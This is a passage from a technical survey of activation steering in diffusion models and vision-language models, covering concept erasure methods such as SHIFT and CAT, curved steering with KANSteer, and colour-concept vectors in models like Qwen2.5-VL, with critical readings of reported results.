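$$\alpha = \gamma \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot c,$$

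where $\gamma$ is a number that the user sets. A linear classifier estimates $p$, the probability that the block's text activations contain the concept. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is 1 at even odds and 9 at 90%, with a maximum of 20. The last factor, $c$, is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept's name, restricted to the range from 0 to 0.15. A prompt unrelated to the concept therefore receives little or no steering. SHIFT also shifts the single CLIP vector that FLUX uses to summarise the prompt.

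The table gives results for FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled version of FLUX that takes four steps. Konovalova and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts and measured the quality of images generated from 5,000 ordinary captions. The last three rows leave out the factor $c$, so their $\gamma$ values are on a different scale.

| Setting | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
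|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 612 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| $\gamma = 225$ | 124 | 31.8 | 31.5 |
| $\gamma = 250$ | 105 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Without $c$, $\gamma = 25$ | 112 | 32.2 | 31.4 |
| Without $c$, $\gamma = 30$ | 85 | 32.3 | 31.2 |
| Without $c$, $\gamma = 35$ | 52 | 32.5 | 30.8 |

The best of the other methods tested left 342 detections. These totals include detections of bellies, armpits and feet. SHIFT at $\gamma = 250$ reduced detections of breasts and genitals from 200 to 34.

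Within each version, more strength removes more nudity but makes ordinary pictures slightly worse. The loss of quality is small because most ordinary captions have nothing to do with nudity. Removing details such as glasses, hats and smiles damages the picture much more. Two people who did not know which pictures were steered found these details in an average of 85% of unsteered pictures. With $\gamma$ at 10, 20 and 30, they found them in 80%, 72% and 49% of pictures, while the LPIPS distance from the original picture, measured outside the region of the detail, was 0.27, 0.42 and 0.54. So the highest strength changed the rest of the picture considerably but still left the detail in about half of the pictures.

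### One vector for all steps

SHIFT computes its vectors at the first denoising step and uses them at every step. For Snoopy, this worked as well as computing separate vectors for each step, and both methods lowered the CLIP score from 28.0 to 18.7. However, Konovalova and colleagues found that the directions at later steps drift away from the first.

The drift does little harm because this kind of steering has little effect at the later steps. Steering only the first two of the four steps lowered the Snoopy score to 18.8, compared with 26.5 for steering only the last two. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis of the same model in which text activations accounted for 90% of the influence on the output at the first step and 5% at the last. The same explanation would not apply to a method that steers image activations.

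The vectors also transfer from the distilled model, schnell, to the full 28-step model, FLUX.1 dev. Without steering, FLUX.1 dev produced 605 detections. Steering with its own vectors reduced this to 152, and steering with schnell's vectors reduced it to 156. The nudity directions in the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for directions of different concepts. Distillation evidently changed the direction somewhat, but not enough to make erasure much less effective.

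Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, use the same vector across several blocks as well as all steps. Each pair replaces the unwanted concept with an acceptable alternative, such as a celebrity's name with "a Caucasian woman". They compute the difference on the text tokens that changed, at a middle block and halfway through generation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they then add this vector to all text tokens in blocks 3 to 10.

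A celebrity detector's score fell from 0.602 to 0.020, and computing a separate vector for each block did no better (0.029). Vectors from early steps erased the celebrities more thoroughly (0.001), but Li and colleagues found that they also changed the layout more. The best step for computing a vector therefore depends partly on how much of the original picture the user wants to keep.

### Several concepts at once

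To erase several concepts at once, SHIFT adds their vectors, each with its own strength. With vectors for the seven I2P categories, it reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40.6% to 14.0% on FLUX.1 schnell. CASteer's averaged vector reduced it from 48.9% to 25.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but because the models differ, the gap may not be due to how the vectors were combined.

The separate vectors for six inappropriate categories were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89, while their similarity to directions for concrete objects was negative. Adding them therefore mostly strengthens one shared direction. This makes it easier to erase the categories together, but a vector for "violence" is likely to affect the other categories too, so it would be poorly suited to removing violence alone.

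### Maps between activation distributions

Subtracting a vector moves every activation by the same amount, or along the same line, but two groups of activations may also differ in how widely they spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a map from one group to the other. Each coordinate $a$ of an activation gets its own line,

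$$T(a) = \omega a + b.$$

Fitting the map $\omega a + b$ for a coordinate means sorting its source and target values, matching them by rank, and choosing $\omega$ and $b$ to minimise the squared errors. Suppose a coordinate has the values 0, 2 and 4 in ordinary pictures and 5, 6 and 7 in watercolours. The difference of means is 4, and adding it gives 4, 6 and 8, which have the right average but too much spread. The fitted line is $0.5a + 5$, which gives 5, 6 and 7. If $\omega$ is fixed at 1, the map just adds the difference of means.

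A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far to move:

$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the activations match the target distribution as closely as a linear map allows, so the strength has a natural maximum. Rodríguez and colleagues also fit the maps layer by layer, applying the earlier maps before fitting the next one. This avoids the overshoot that can occur when a method computes every layer's vector on the unsteered model.

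The tests covered six styles, including anime and watercolour. On SDXL, the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the style rose from about 12% to about 95% at $\lambda = 1$, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The method also helped with negation. Generators often draw a pink elephant when a prompt asks for a picture without one, and the elephant gradually disappeared as $\lambda$ increased. In the language-model tests, though, the fitted lines reduced toxic text no better than adding the difference of means with the same $\lambda$, so allowing for the spread isn't always useful.

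Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, go further and replace the line with a small neural network. A curved map can do things that a fixed shift cannot. If half of the unsafe activations have to move left and the other half right, their average shift is zero. Their method, CAT, averages the activations of all tokens into $\bar z$ and adds the same change to every token:

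$$z' = z + \alpha\, g(\bar z)\left(T(\bar z) - \bar z\right).$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if $\bar z$ falls in the region that unsafe prompts occupy and 0 otherwise. The best version for one of the two models omitted the gate. The training data are 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, such as a person growing lettuce indoors and a person growing marijuana indoors. Training moves the activations of each unsafe prompt to those of its safe partner and penalises any change to activations that are already safe.

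Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the methods on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, which predicts image tokens instead of removing noise. They report the best setting for each method. CLIP scores measure how well images match ordinary captions, so higher is better.

| Method | Z-Image, unsafe | Z-Image, CLIP | Infinity, unsafe | Infinity, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
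| Difference of means | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| One line per coordinate | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

They conclude that a single linear direction cannot solve the problem. The Infinity results partly support this, but the Z-Image results do not. The test set is a tenth of the data and has 230 unsafe prompts. On Z-Image, CAT does better than the difference of means by only six images, and its CLIP score is slightly lower. The difference of means is therefore a strong baseline for a safety filter, though a curved map may still be worthwhile for other attributes, given Butt and colleagues' evidence of curvature in FLUX.

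With the map that fits a separate line to each coordinate, both models produced few unsafe images, but mainly because the map ruined the images. Rodríguez and colleagues did not have this problem when they used the same kind of map on SDXL and FLUX. The two groups steered different models and layers, which may explain the different results.

CAT's effect also depended on which part of the model it steered. On Z-Image, steering only the text encoder left 2.2% of pictures unsafe, a lower share than when CAT steered both the text encoder and the image network. Steering only the image network did not help. On Infinity, CAT worked only when it steered both.

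### Sparse autoencoders and replaced activations

A difference of means gives one direction per concept. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions $d_k$ without labels and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k\,d_k, \qquad \text{with most } f_k = 0.$$

To erase a concept, researchers find the directions that are active mainly when the concept is present, and reduce or reverse their coefficients $f_k$. If the autoencoder has one direction for cartoon characters in general and another for Snoopy, they can suppress the Snoopy direction and keep the general one. SAeUron, by Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja, applies this approach to diffusion models.

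Gaintseva and colleagues object that these autoencoders take a lot of training, give unstable results and offer no control in advance over which concepts they will separate. In their comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron left 18 nudity detections with an FID of 14.37, and CASteer left 7 with an FID of 13.02. The gap is small compared with the 646 detections without steering, and the comparison comes from CASteer's own developers. A contrastive vector is simpler for a known concept, but an autoencoder may be worth the extra training for exploring what a model represents or erasing many concepts with the same set of directions.

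*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) overwrites activations instead of subtracting from them. It runs one prompt with the concept and one without it, and finds the feed-forward activations that matter more for the first. During generation, it replaces only these with average values from the second. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced nudity detections from 665 to 6, with a slightly better FID than the original model's. Gaintseva and colleagues had found that steering outside the cross-attention layers ruined the pictures. *ActErase* shows that steering feed-forward layers can work if the method leaves most activations unchanged.

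### Steering compared with unlearning

Steering hides a concept but leaves it in the model's weights. CASteer and SHIFT both normally use extra code to change activations during generation, and anyone who runs the model without that code gets unsteered images. Konovalova and colleagues therefore present SHIFT as a tool for hosted services, where users can send prompts but can't access the weights. The operator can turn the steering off or change its strength at any time.

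Unlearning methods aim to make a model unable to draw the concept by changing its weights. This is the right goal for a model that people can download, but fine-tuning a large generator for each new concept is slow. SHIFT takes about 8 minutes to prepare for an object and 16 for nudity, compared with a reported 48 minutes per concept for EraseAnything, an unlearning method for FLUX.

CASteer can also become a change to the weights. If the method uses one vector per layer and treats positive and negative readings alike, the subtraction is a matrix multiplication, which Gaintseva and colleagues merge into the last weight matrix $W$ of each cross-attention layer:

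$$W' = (I - \beta s s^\top)\,W.$$

Steering then needs no extra code or computation. But the edit changes only one direction in the output of these layers, and the text encoder and the rest of the network retain what they learned about the concept. Setting $\beta = 1$ removes that direction from the layer's output. Setting $\beta = 2$ only reverses its sign, so applying the same edit again restores the original weights, because $(I - 2ss^\top)^2 = I$.

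As Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge, neither steering nor current unlearning methods reliably stop a determined user from recovering a concept.

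## Whether visual attributes lie on straight lines

Adding a fixed vector can make a face smile or remove a cartoon character, but it does not follow that half of the vector gives half a smile. The word "linear" covers three separate claims about an attribute:

1. A linear probe can detect it in the activations.
2. Adding one vector switches it on.
3. Its intermediate degrees lie along that vector, in order.

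Suppose five levels of curliness, from straight hair to coily hair, give the average activations (0,0), (3,4), (6,6), (9,4) and (12,0). The first coordinate rises by 3 at every level, so a linear probe can recover the level perfectly. Adding (12,0) to the activation for straight hair gives the activation for coily hair. But adding half of that vector gives (6,0), while wavy hair, the middle level, is at (6,6). No level of curl produces (6,0), so the model may not draw wavy hair from that activation.

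Something similar happens in a language model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changes where the model breaks the line. A difference of means therefore works here, but different pairs of counts need different vectors.

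Detection and switching are related in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 behaviours in a Llama chat model and found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. But even if a direction can be used to detect an attribute and switch it on or off, the attribute's intermediate degrees may not lie on that line. This matters for an age slider, which depends on those intermediate degrees, but not for a filter that erases nudity.

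### Five levels of an attribute in FLUX

Butt and colleagues tested the third claim by having FLUX.1 generate the intermediate levels. For each attribute, they wrote five prompts that differed in a single phrase and ran all five from the same starting noise. For age, the phrases were "preteen", "teenage", "young adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly". Other attributes included hair length, facial expression, weather, the phases of the moon and the life cycle of a butterfly.

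They recorded what block 18, the last block with separate text and image streams, adds to each image patch. When they set this contribution to zero, the attribute disappeared and the later blocks did not restore it. A few patches had values 120 to 160 times as large as the median, which would have dominated any least-squares fit. Zeroing the 1% of patches with the largest values left the picture and the attribute unchanged, so they excluded those patches from the fit.

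Next, they drew a line from the average activation at the first level to the average at the fifth, using 700 random seeds, and tested it on other seeds. Their measure, the residual norm $\rho$, is 0 if the displacement to a level lies along the line and 1 if it is perpendicular to it. A correction removes the effect of random noise in the averages. For every attribute, $\rho$ was above 0.4 at all three intermediate levels, and usually above 0.7.

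Butt and colleagues conclude that at best 30% of the displacement lies along the line. This follows from $\rho = 0.7$ if $\rho$ is a ratio of squared lengths, but they define it only in words, and the word "norm" suggests a ratio of lengths. In that case, a value of 0.7 leaves $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}$, or 71%, of the length along the line. For comparison, the middle level in the hair example, at (6,6), is equally far along the line and away from it, and its ratio of lengths is 0.71. "At best" is too strong on either reading, because a level with $\rho$ between 0.4 and 0.7 has more than 30% along the line. The levels lie well off the line, but perhaps not as far as the 30% figure implies.

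### KANSteer

To follow the intermediate levels, Butt and colleagues replace the fixed vector with a curve. Their method, KANSteer, uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which is built from learned functions of one variable. It works as follows:

1. An encoder $e$ converts a patch's activation $x$ into a single number $z = e(x)$, its position along the attribute.
2. A decoder $\gamma$ converts each position into a point in activation space. Every coordinate of the point is its own smooth function of $z$, so the points form a curve.
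3. Training makes the differences between points on the curve match the differences between real activations at each pair of levels $i$ and $j$. It also penalises positions that are out of order:

$$L = \sum_{i<j}\left\|\gamma(z_j)-\gamma(z_i)-(x_j-x_i)\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i<j}\max(0,\,z_i-z_j).$$

4. To steer by $\alpha$, the method moves that far along the curve and adds the resulting change:

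$$x' = x + \gamma(e(x)+\alpha) - \gamma(e(x)).$$

If the curve is a straight line, $\gamma(z) = c + zw$, the last formula reduces to ordinary steering, $x' = x + \alpha w$. If the curve bends, the added vector depends on the starting point. In the hair example, if each level is one unit of $z$, steering by 1 adds (3,4) to straight hair but (3,−2) to wavy hair.

The table compares a fixed vector with KANSteer, with the fixed vector's result first in each cell. FID measures the distance from pictures that FLUX generates when the prompt names the level. The last column gives the share of the variation between levels that each method fails to reproduce in new activations.

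| Setting | Directional CLIP | FID | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, one step | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 | 62% → 47% |
| FLUX.1 schnell, four steps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 | 49% → 45% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 | 54% → 48% |
| FLUX.1 schnell, fitted to levels 1–3 only | 0.050 → 0.110 | 89.1 → 61.7 | 69% → 55% |

KANSteer did better on every measure, even though the researchers fitted the curve only to one-step activations and reused it for the other two configurations. In the example pictures, the fixed vector left hair straight over much of the range and then suddenly curled it, while KANSteer produced wavy hair in between.

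### How much of the improvement comes from the curve?

Even on one-step schnell, the curve leaves 47% of the variance unexplained. With four steps, it explains only four percentage points more than the line, yet directional CLIP improves by as much as it does with one step. A closer fit to the activations therefore probably does not explain the whole improvement.

Part of the difference between KANSteer and the fixed vector may come from how they treat patches. The fixed vector makes the same change to every patch, including the background, while KANSteer estimates each patch's position and can move some patches further than others. It could do so even if all the points lay on one straight line, as long as they were unevenly spaced. Comparing KANSteer with a fixed direction whose strength varies by patch would separate this effect from that of curvature.

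The fitted curves are also fairly straight. Butt and colleagues measured the share of each curve's variance that a straight line fails to capture. It reached about 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. A line can capture most of the variance and still fit the intermediate levels poorly, leaving large residual norms. In the hair example, the best straight line misses 24% of the variance across the five levels, yet the residual norms of the middle three are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.41, if these norms compare lengths.

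Nor can a bend between the endpoints explain why a fixed vector fails at the far end, because the difference between the endpoints leads there by construction. These are the results at the fifth level on one-step schnell, again with the fixed vector first:

| Attribute | Directional CLIP | LPIPS from the unsteered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Hair curliness | 0.139 → 0.283 | 0.493 → 0.386 |
| Moon phase | 0.195 → 0.227 | 0.229 → 0.041 |
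| Human age | 0.256 → 0.314 | 0.274 → 0.230 |
| Facial expression | 0.177 → 0.195 | 0.219 → 0.294 |
| Weather | 0.249 → 0.374 | 0.742 → 0.538 |
| Season | 0.194 → 0.303 | 0.370 → 0.558 |
| Butterfly | 0.012 → 0.108 | 0.068 → 0.229 |
| Beard length | 0.139 → 0.251 | 0.422 → 0.390 |
| Dog age | 0.274 → 0.310 | 0.635 → 0.435 |
| Hair length | 0.029 → 0.219 | 0.134 → 0.289 |

For the butterfly and hair length, the fixed vector barely moved the picture in the right direction. That vector had to fit all five levels at once, and the plain difference between the endpoints might have reached the fifth level more easily. KANSteer also changed the picture more for four of the ten attributes (expression, season, butterfly and hair length), so its higher scores on those four may partly reflect a stronger edit. On the other six, it scored higher with a smaller change, which is better evidence for the method.

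Butt and colleagues also fitted KANSteer and the fixed vector to the first three levels and steered towards the last two. KANSteer again did better, which they take as a sign that its curve captures a continuous structure. But outside the fitted range, every coordinate of the curve follows the same function multiplied by its own constant, so the path there is a straight line. The result shows that KANSteer continues in a better direction than the fixed vector, but it doesn't show that KANSteer can predict how the attribute's path bends.

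The choice of levels also matters. A chrysalis does not look like a blend of a caterpillar and a butterfly, and "sobbing" and "laughing" may both open the mouth while "neutral" closes it. Age and beard length are fairer tests of a straight line, but even there a phrase may have side effects, such as different clothes for a teenager, that would push its level off the line. The experiments also cover only one family of models, and the fits use a single block. They are good evidence that a fixed vector makes a poor slider for many attributes in FLUX.1, but weaker evidence about diffusion models in general.

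### Curved edits in GANs

GAN researchers had tested curved edits five years earlier. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, worked in StyleGAN2's intermediate space W. A straight edit moves the latent vector $w$ at a constant velocity. They replaced the constant with a small network $f$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{f(w)}{\|f(w)\|}.$$

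The direction can now change along the path and differ between starting pictures. Training uses an attribute classifier so that the path changes the target attribute and keeps the others fixed. As a control, Khrulkov and colleagues trained a constant direction with the same objective, which separates the benefit of a curved path from the benefit of better training.

Twenty-one people compared pairs of edits of faces and natural landscapes. The table gives the curved method's lead in percentage points.

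| Compared with | Faces: attribute change | Faces: identity | Landscapes: attribute change | Landscapes: identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | +34 | +4 | +47 | −20 |
| Trained straight direction | +10 | +5 | +48 | +31 |

On faces, the curved edits' lead in attribute change shrinks from 34 points to 10 when the straight direction gets the same training, so most of the improvement over InterFaceGAN came from the training. On landscapes, the lead stays at about 48 points. When the target was lush vegetation, the straight edits made the ground greener, while the curved ones added trees and grass. InterFaceGAN preserved the landscapes better only because it often made no visible change.

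How well the straight methods worked also depended on the attribute. InterFaceGAN did as well as the curved method on smiling and bushy eyebrows, which involve small, local changes. Wavy hair and grey hair were among the hardest attributes for both straight methods. But Wu and colleagues had found a single style channel that controls grey hair in StyleGAN2, so an attribute that is hard to edit with a straight shift in W can be easy to edit with a straight shift in another space. The style-channel edit and the curved edit also differ in what they change, since the curved path aged the whole face along with the hair.

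These results mainly concern the second claim, that one vector can switch an attribute on. Khrulkov and colleagues argue that if the two groups of latent vectors have complicated shapes, any single shift may miss the target for some starting pictures. The same attribute can then need a different direction for each picture, even if its degrees lie on a straight line within each picture.

### Curved-space accounts of diffusion features

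The shape of an attribute's path doesn't show whether the space it runs through is curved. The curved path in the hair example lies in a flat space, and a path through a curved space can look simple. Park and colleagues treat the space of noisy images in a U-Net diffusion model as curved, but assume that h-space is flat. They base this assumption on Kwon and colleagues' finding that the same shift in h-space has a similar effect on different images.

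The flat space then provides a way to measure distance in the curved one. The length of a small change $v$ to the noisy picture is the length of the change it causes at the bottleneck:

$$\|v\|^2_{\text{pb}} = v^\top J^\top J\,v,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the bottleneck activation with respect to the noisy picture. The editing directions are the unit vectors with the greatest length by this measure. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) also extends curved geometry to the noise space of diffusion models.

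A direction found on one picture does not apply directly to another, so Park and colleagues converted it to a bottleneck direction, projected it onto the directions available at the second picture, and converted it back. This gave consistent edits at the noisiest step but unsatisfactory ones at later steps, when the available directions differed more between pictures. Some edits in Stable Diffusion also changed the picture abruptly. Park and colleagues left open whether the activations of diffusion transformers are flat. The bent paths in FLUX.1 do not settle this, because they could lie in a flat space.

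*GeoNaviDiff* treats h-space itself as curved, at least locally. It scales the bottleneck activations at each step to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, and then moves along the surface. A straight shift $\Delta h$ changes the length of an activation $h$:

$$\|h+\lambda\Delta h\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\lambda\,h\cdot\Delta h + \lambda^2\|\Delta h\|^2.$$

Even a shift at right angles to $h$ makes $h$ longer. The length of $h$ is correlated with the length of the activations in the U-Net's skip connections, and Jeong and colleagues found that breaking this relation causes visible artefacts. A perpendicular shift as long as $h$ lengthens it by 41%, but a shift one fifth as long lengthens it by only 2%, which may be one reason that straight edits in h-space look good at moderate strengths.

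On faces, *GeoNaviDiff* has an FID of 26.8, compared with 53.9 for Asyrp, which adds straight shifts. But the two methods also differ in other ways. *GeoNaviDiff* takes its controls from StyleGAN's style channels, uses one network for all attributes where Asyrp trains one for each, and computes every shift from the unedited picture so that errors don't build up. In example pictures that add these parts one by one, moving along the sphere preserves identity better, but the FID scores do not isolate its contribution. Staying on the sphere also keeps the activation's length constant, but it doesn't show whether "slightly wavy" lies between "straight" and "curly".

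### Curves in language models

Language models also have curved representations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They still call these features linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions. The features are non-linear only in that one dimension is not enough to represent them.

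Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such curves are a compromise for a network that has to distinguish many values. A curve in a few dimensions uses fewer dimensions than giving each value its own, and it separates neighbouring values better than a straight line does. The same argument could apply to age or curliness in an image generator, though nobody has shown that it explains the curves in FLUX.

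Steering in a straight line fails in similar ways in language and video models. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves through a Llama model's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and people's ages. Moving along a curve shifted the model's answer through the values in order. Moving in a straight line made the answer jump between values that are not neighbours, and the outputs were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones. They found the same in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car drove up the hill on the curved path, but on the straight path it blurred and then jumped to its destination.

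A curve that fits well over one range may fit poorly over a wider one. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's character counts with a fixed helix. The R² was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300.

There may also be nothing meaningful between the points that a curve connects. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer changed the model's behaviour little near each day and quickly in between. In ordinary text, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty. The gaps didn't represent the time of day either. Moving a Wednesday activation towards Thursday hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it off the circle in another direction changed the prediction by one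 or two hours. Sudden jumps during steering therefore don't prove that the path should have been curved, because following the curve can also produce them.

Butt and colleagues argue that images differ from text because an image generator can draw the states between two levels, whereas a language model doesn't need to represent a day between Monday and Tuesday. Their pictures support this, but their test with held-out levels covered only levels beyond the fitted range. One could test the space in between by fitting the curve to "straight", "wavy" and "coily" and checking whether it passes near "slightly wavy" and "curly".

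## Reading and steering visual concepts inside vision-language models

Vision-language models output text, so researchers can test a visual concept direction by adding it to the model's activations and asking a question about the image. For example, adding a direction for blue might change the answer about a rose's color from "red" to "blue". Depending on where researchers add the direction, it may change the model's representation of the rose or only its choice of words.

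### From image patches to tokens

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies three models that turn a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 image tokens, each covering a square 28 pixels wide. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the vision encoder and the connecting network produce each image token as a vector of 3,584 numbers, the same size as a word token.

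Researchers can compute a concept vector anywhere they can add one. They can average over only the image tokens that cover an object, or use the last token of the prompt, where the model has combined the picture with the question. They can also use word tokens, including those in the text-only language model that the vision-language model was built on.

### Colour vectors tested on photographs

Savietto and colleagues computed colour vectors from drawings of a single coloured shape on a white background, using one exact shade for each of six colours. For each colour $c$, they averaged the relevant image tokens and subtracted the overall average:

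$$v_c = \mu_c - \mu_{\text{all}}.$$

They call this the centroid method. It is a difference of means with all the examples as the negative group. To change colour $A$ into colour $B$, they scale both vectors to length 1 and replace every image token $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h\cdot v_A)\,v_B.$$

The token's own reading of colour $A$ sets the strength of the edit, so there is no $\alpha$ to choose. A token with a red reading of 5 gains 5 units of blue, while a background token with a reading near zero hardly changes. The edit happens before the language model processes the picture, so it alters the visual input and not just the wording of the answer.

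The test used 60 real photographs, ten per colour, each with one main object. Savietto and colleagues kept the cases in which the model named the original colour correctly and steered it towards each of the other five colours. They compared the centroid vectors with directions from trained classifiers. The table gives the share of edits after which the model named the new colour.

| Direction | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
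|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Classifier | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Classifier, after PCA | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

Vectors made from flat, computer-drawn colours therefore worked on photographs with shadows and varied shades. Shape was much harder to change. On photographs of objects such as road signs, the centroid vectors changed the named shape in 19.7% of cases for Qwen, 1.1% for InternVL and 25.8% for Gemma. Savietto and colleagues suggest this is because the drawn shapes are too unlike natural ones. Editing each token separately may also work less well for shape because a shape spans many tokens, while a single token can contain a colour.

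They also made vectors for combinations such as "red square" and tested them on drawings with several objects. An edit counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third. Centroid vectors succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 35.9% for InternVL and 75.3% for Gemma. Each object has its own tokens in these models, so an edit can change one object without changing another, whereas CLIP's final vector represents all the objects in a picture at once.

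### Why accurate classifiers steered badly

The colour classifiers were at least 99.6% accurate on new drawings, but steering with their directions almost never changed Qwen's or Gemma's answers. As with other linearly separable concepts, the direction that separates the groups may be very different from the direction in which the activation moves when the colour changes.

Suppose that changing red to blue shifts an activation by $\delta = (4,1)$, and that within each colour the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 4 and the second 0.1. The direction that best separates the colours is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (0.25, 100)$, which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the colours are ten standard deviations apart. A classifier that uses this direction is nearly perfect, but the direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the real shift. Steering along it leaves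 the first coordinate almost unchanged, so the language model's answer stays the same if it depends on that coordinate.

Savietto and colleagues call such directions shortcuts. To remove them, they ran PCA on the classifier directions for all 36 combinations of colour and shape and kept ten components, because six colours and six shapes need five dimensions each if colour and shape add independently. This helped on all three models, but made the classifiers better than centroids only on InternVL.

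A less accurate classifier can provide a better steering direction. In the tests with coloured shapes, the main classifier detected the right combination in Qwen 99.9% of the time, but its direction never steered successfully. Another classifier, which averaged all the image tokens, was 88.3% accurate, and its direction steered successfully in 53.5% of cases.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for steering with the difference of means, $\delta$, based on a proof by Nora Belrose. The argument assumes that later layers read the concept with a linear score $w\cdot h + b$, where $w$ is unknown. If the score predicts the concept better than a constant guess does, then $w\cdot\delta > 0$, because otherwise the positive examples would score no higher on average than the negative ones.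 Adding $\delta$ therefore raises every such score, while adding a vector in any other direction would lower at least one of them.

This guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, and it does not rule out side effects. Centroids also do not always work better in practice. When Wang and colleagues steered a diffusion model towards one breed of dog, a learned direction worked much better than the difference of means. The comparison by Savietto and colleagues is also confounded because the colour classifiers were trained on crowded scenes, while the centroids were computed from pictures of single shapes.

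### Overlapping vectors and wrong answers

Savietto and colleagues then tested whether models make more mistakes about objects whose vectors point in similar directions. They drew scenes with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked the models, for example, whether a purple heart was present. For each scene, they found the object whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the target's. They grouped the scenes by this similarity and measured the accuracy in each group.

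Accuracy fell as the objects became more similar. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar objects made the models both miss targets and report absent ones.

These correlations look stronger than they would for individual scenes, because averaging within groups removes much of the scatter. The similarity between two vectors depends mainly on whether the objects share a colour, a shape or neither. A purple star may be confusing just because another object is also purple, and the result would look the same whether or not overlapping vectors cause the error.

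Their second test better separates the vectors from the visible features. The model chooses which of 4 to 12 coloured squares is closest to a target colour. The vectors for 100 hues form a closed but uneven loop, with the greens bunched together, so similarity between vectors differs from distance on the colour wheel. Savietto and colleagues used both measures to calculate how clearly the chosen square stood out from the others. The results correlated with the model's confidence at 0.78 to 0.84 for vector similarity and 0.60 to 0.66 for colour-wheel distance. But the two measures predicted the model's choice about equally well, with accuracy of roughly 70% to 75% for vector similarity and 67% to 72% for colour-wheel distance.

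### Vectors computed from text alone

Contrastive images may be unnecessary if words and images share directions. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took vectors from text-only models and added them to vision-language models built from those models. In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange square and added a text vector for "red" to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the most probable colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

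These vectors were mainly intended to improve answers about counting and spatial relations. Each comes from sentences about one concept, in which the word expressing that concept is marked. The vector is the average activation of the marked words minus the average of the other words in the same sentences. It shifts activations towards those of words used for counting or for describing where things are, rather than towards a particular number or position.

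Gan and colleagues added the vectors to the image tokens, the question tokens or both, but never to the answer. They chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a visual question benchmark, and tested on 150 others. For prompting, they had GPT-4o write 30 instructions per concept and kept the one that worked best on those 500 to 600 questions.

Applying vectors to both kinds of token raised spatial accuracy from 76.0% to 81.3% on PaliGemma2-3B, from 79.3% to 83.3% on PaliGemma2-10B and from 73.3% to 80.7% on Idefics3. Prompting lowered spatial accuracy by two points on both PaliGemma2 models and raised it by two on Idefics3. The gains in counting were at most 2.7 points (four questions out of 150), which could easily be chance.

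The same layers and strengths were then tested on five other datasets. The table gives the average change across the three models, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Prompting | Text vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | Spatial relations | +0.2 | +6.3 |
| What'sUp-B | Spatial relations | +0.8 | +3.8 |
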